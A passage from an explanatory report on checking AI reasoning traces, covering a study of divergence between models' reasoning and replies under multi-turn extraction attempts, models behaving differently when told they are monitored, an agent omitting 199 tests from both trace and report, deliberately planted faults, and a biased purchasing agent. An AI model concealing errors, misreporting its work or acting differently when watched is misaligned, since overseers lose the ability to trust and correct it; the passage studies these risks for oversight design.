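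In these protocols, Bob can reject an argument without naming a false step, so the overseer has no specific error to return to the model for repair. The overseer can only refuse the conclusion or ask for a different argument.

### When the trace and the behaviour disagree

All these methods check the model's written argument, which may have little to do with what the model does. Kasu, Lukas and Poppi (2026), in *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*, compared the reasoning of three small open models with their visible replies. In each of 450 conversations, another model spent 15 turns trying to obtain restricted technical information, such as details of unpatched security flaws. Three small judge models labelled the reasoning and the reply at each turn as safe or unsafe.

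The labels for the reasoning and the reply differed in 2,931 of 6,750 turns (43%). In most of these, the reasoning was unsafe and the reply was safe. The opposite case is worse for an overseer who reads only the reasoning, because they would find no faulty step. Of the 1,664 unsafe replies, 481 (29%) followed reasoning that the judges had labelled safe. Sometimes the model correctly noted in its reasoning that it should refuse, then supplied the harmful material anyway.

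Kasu and colleagues also report that telling a model it was being monitored could increase the share of turns in which unsafe reasoning preceded a safe reply. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, this share was 47.6% when the model was told outputs were logged and 29.3% when it was told the channel was private. But in a second comparison, the share was almost the same whether the model was told it was serving a monitored free user (53.1%) or an unmonitored paying one (52.7%). For one of the other models, the share was slightly lower in the logged condition than in the private one. The effect of monitoring is therefore uncertain. The labels are also uncertain, since small models assigned them and the study covered a single type of request.

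Anyone who compared the reasoning with the reply could at least see the disagreements. An overseer can check for them routinely by confirming that the final action follows from the last step of the trace. This check won't catch the research agent's omission, because its trace and report both leave out the same 199 tests. The study by Kasu and colleagues didn't look for omissions of this kind. To find them, the overseer needs a record that the model didn't write, such as a log kept by the software that ran the tests.

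### Who should make the repair

An honest model that learns of one error may notice and correct others like it, but a model that is hiding its errors has a reason to correct only the one the verifier caught. Any other errors then remain in a trace that has been reviewed and repaired. Sending the trace back to the same verifier may not help, since it missed those errors the first time.

If a fault looks deliberate, the overseer should stop returning locations to the model that wrote it. Another model, preferably from a different developer, can redo the work. It should start from the original task and sources, because the first model also wrote the steps before the fault, and those may be faulty too. Starting over loses the main benefit of backtracking, which is that the earlier steps can be reused.

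A new author isn't always enough, because another agent analysing the same data could find the same ten chance results and report one in good faith. The overseer would need new data, on which a chance finding has only about a 5% probability of being significant again.

Before reusing anything from the old trace, people should read all of it, including the parts that verifiers passed. They should also recheck earlier work by the same model, at least where it had a similar incentive to mislead, because the overseer accepted that work based on error rates measured on unintentional mistakes.

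An error's step number doesn't show whether it was deliberate, and a single error is seldom enough to tell, but a pattern across many traces can be. Suppose a purchasing agent chooses between two suppliers, and the overseer suspects that it favours one of them. Honest mistakes would help each supplier equally often. Assume that a biased agent's errors would always help the supplier it favours, and that the overseer initially gives the suspicion a 1% probability. Five located errors that all help the suspected supplier would then raise the probability to 24%, and ten would raise it to 91%. A probability of 24% would justify closer auditing, and 91% would justify taking the agent off the job. To see such a pattern, the overseer has to record whom each error helped as well as where it was. If the model repairs an error and nobody records it, that evidence is lost.

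In the repair experiments by Tyen, Choi, Canale and their colleagues, the model had no reason to protect its mistakes, so their success rates can't be carried over to a model that does. An overseer can test this case directly:

1. A model writes traces for tasks with known answers. For half of them it works normally. For the other half it has instructions to include a fault that a reviewer would miss, and to record the location where only the experimenters can see it.
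2. Verifiers mark all the traces without knowing which half each came from.
3. The experimenters return the true location of each fault to three repairers: the original model with its instructions still in force, a fresh copy without them, and a different model that receives only the task and its sources.
4. People read every repaired trace in full and count the faults that remain, including new ones.

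Comparing the two halves of the second stage shows how much worse localization gets when the author tries to hide the fault. The third stage shows how much the result depends on who makes the repair. A model told to hide a fault may do it differently from one with its own reasons, so good results would still be weaker evidence than bad ones.
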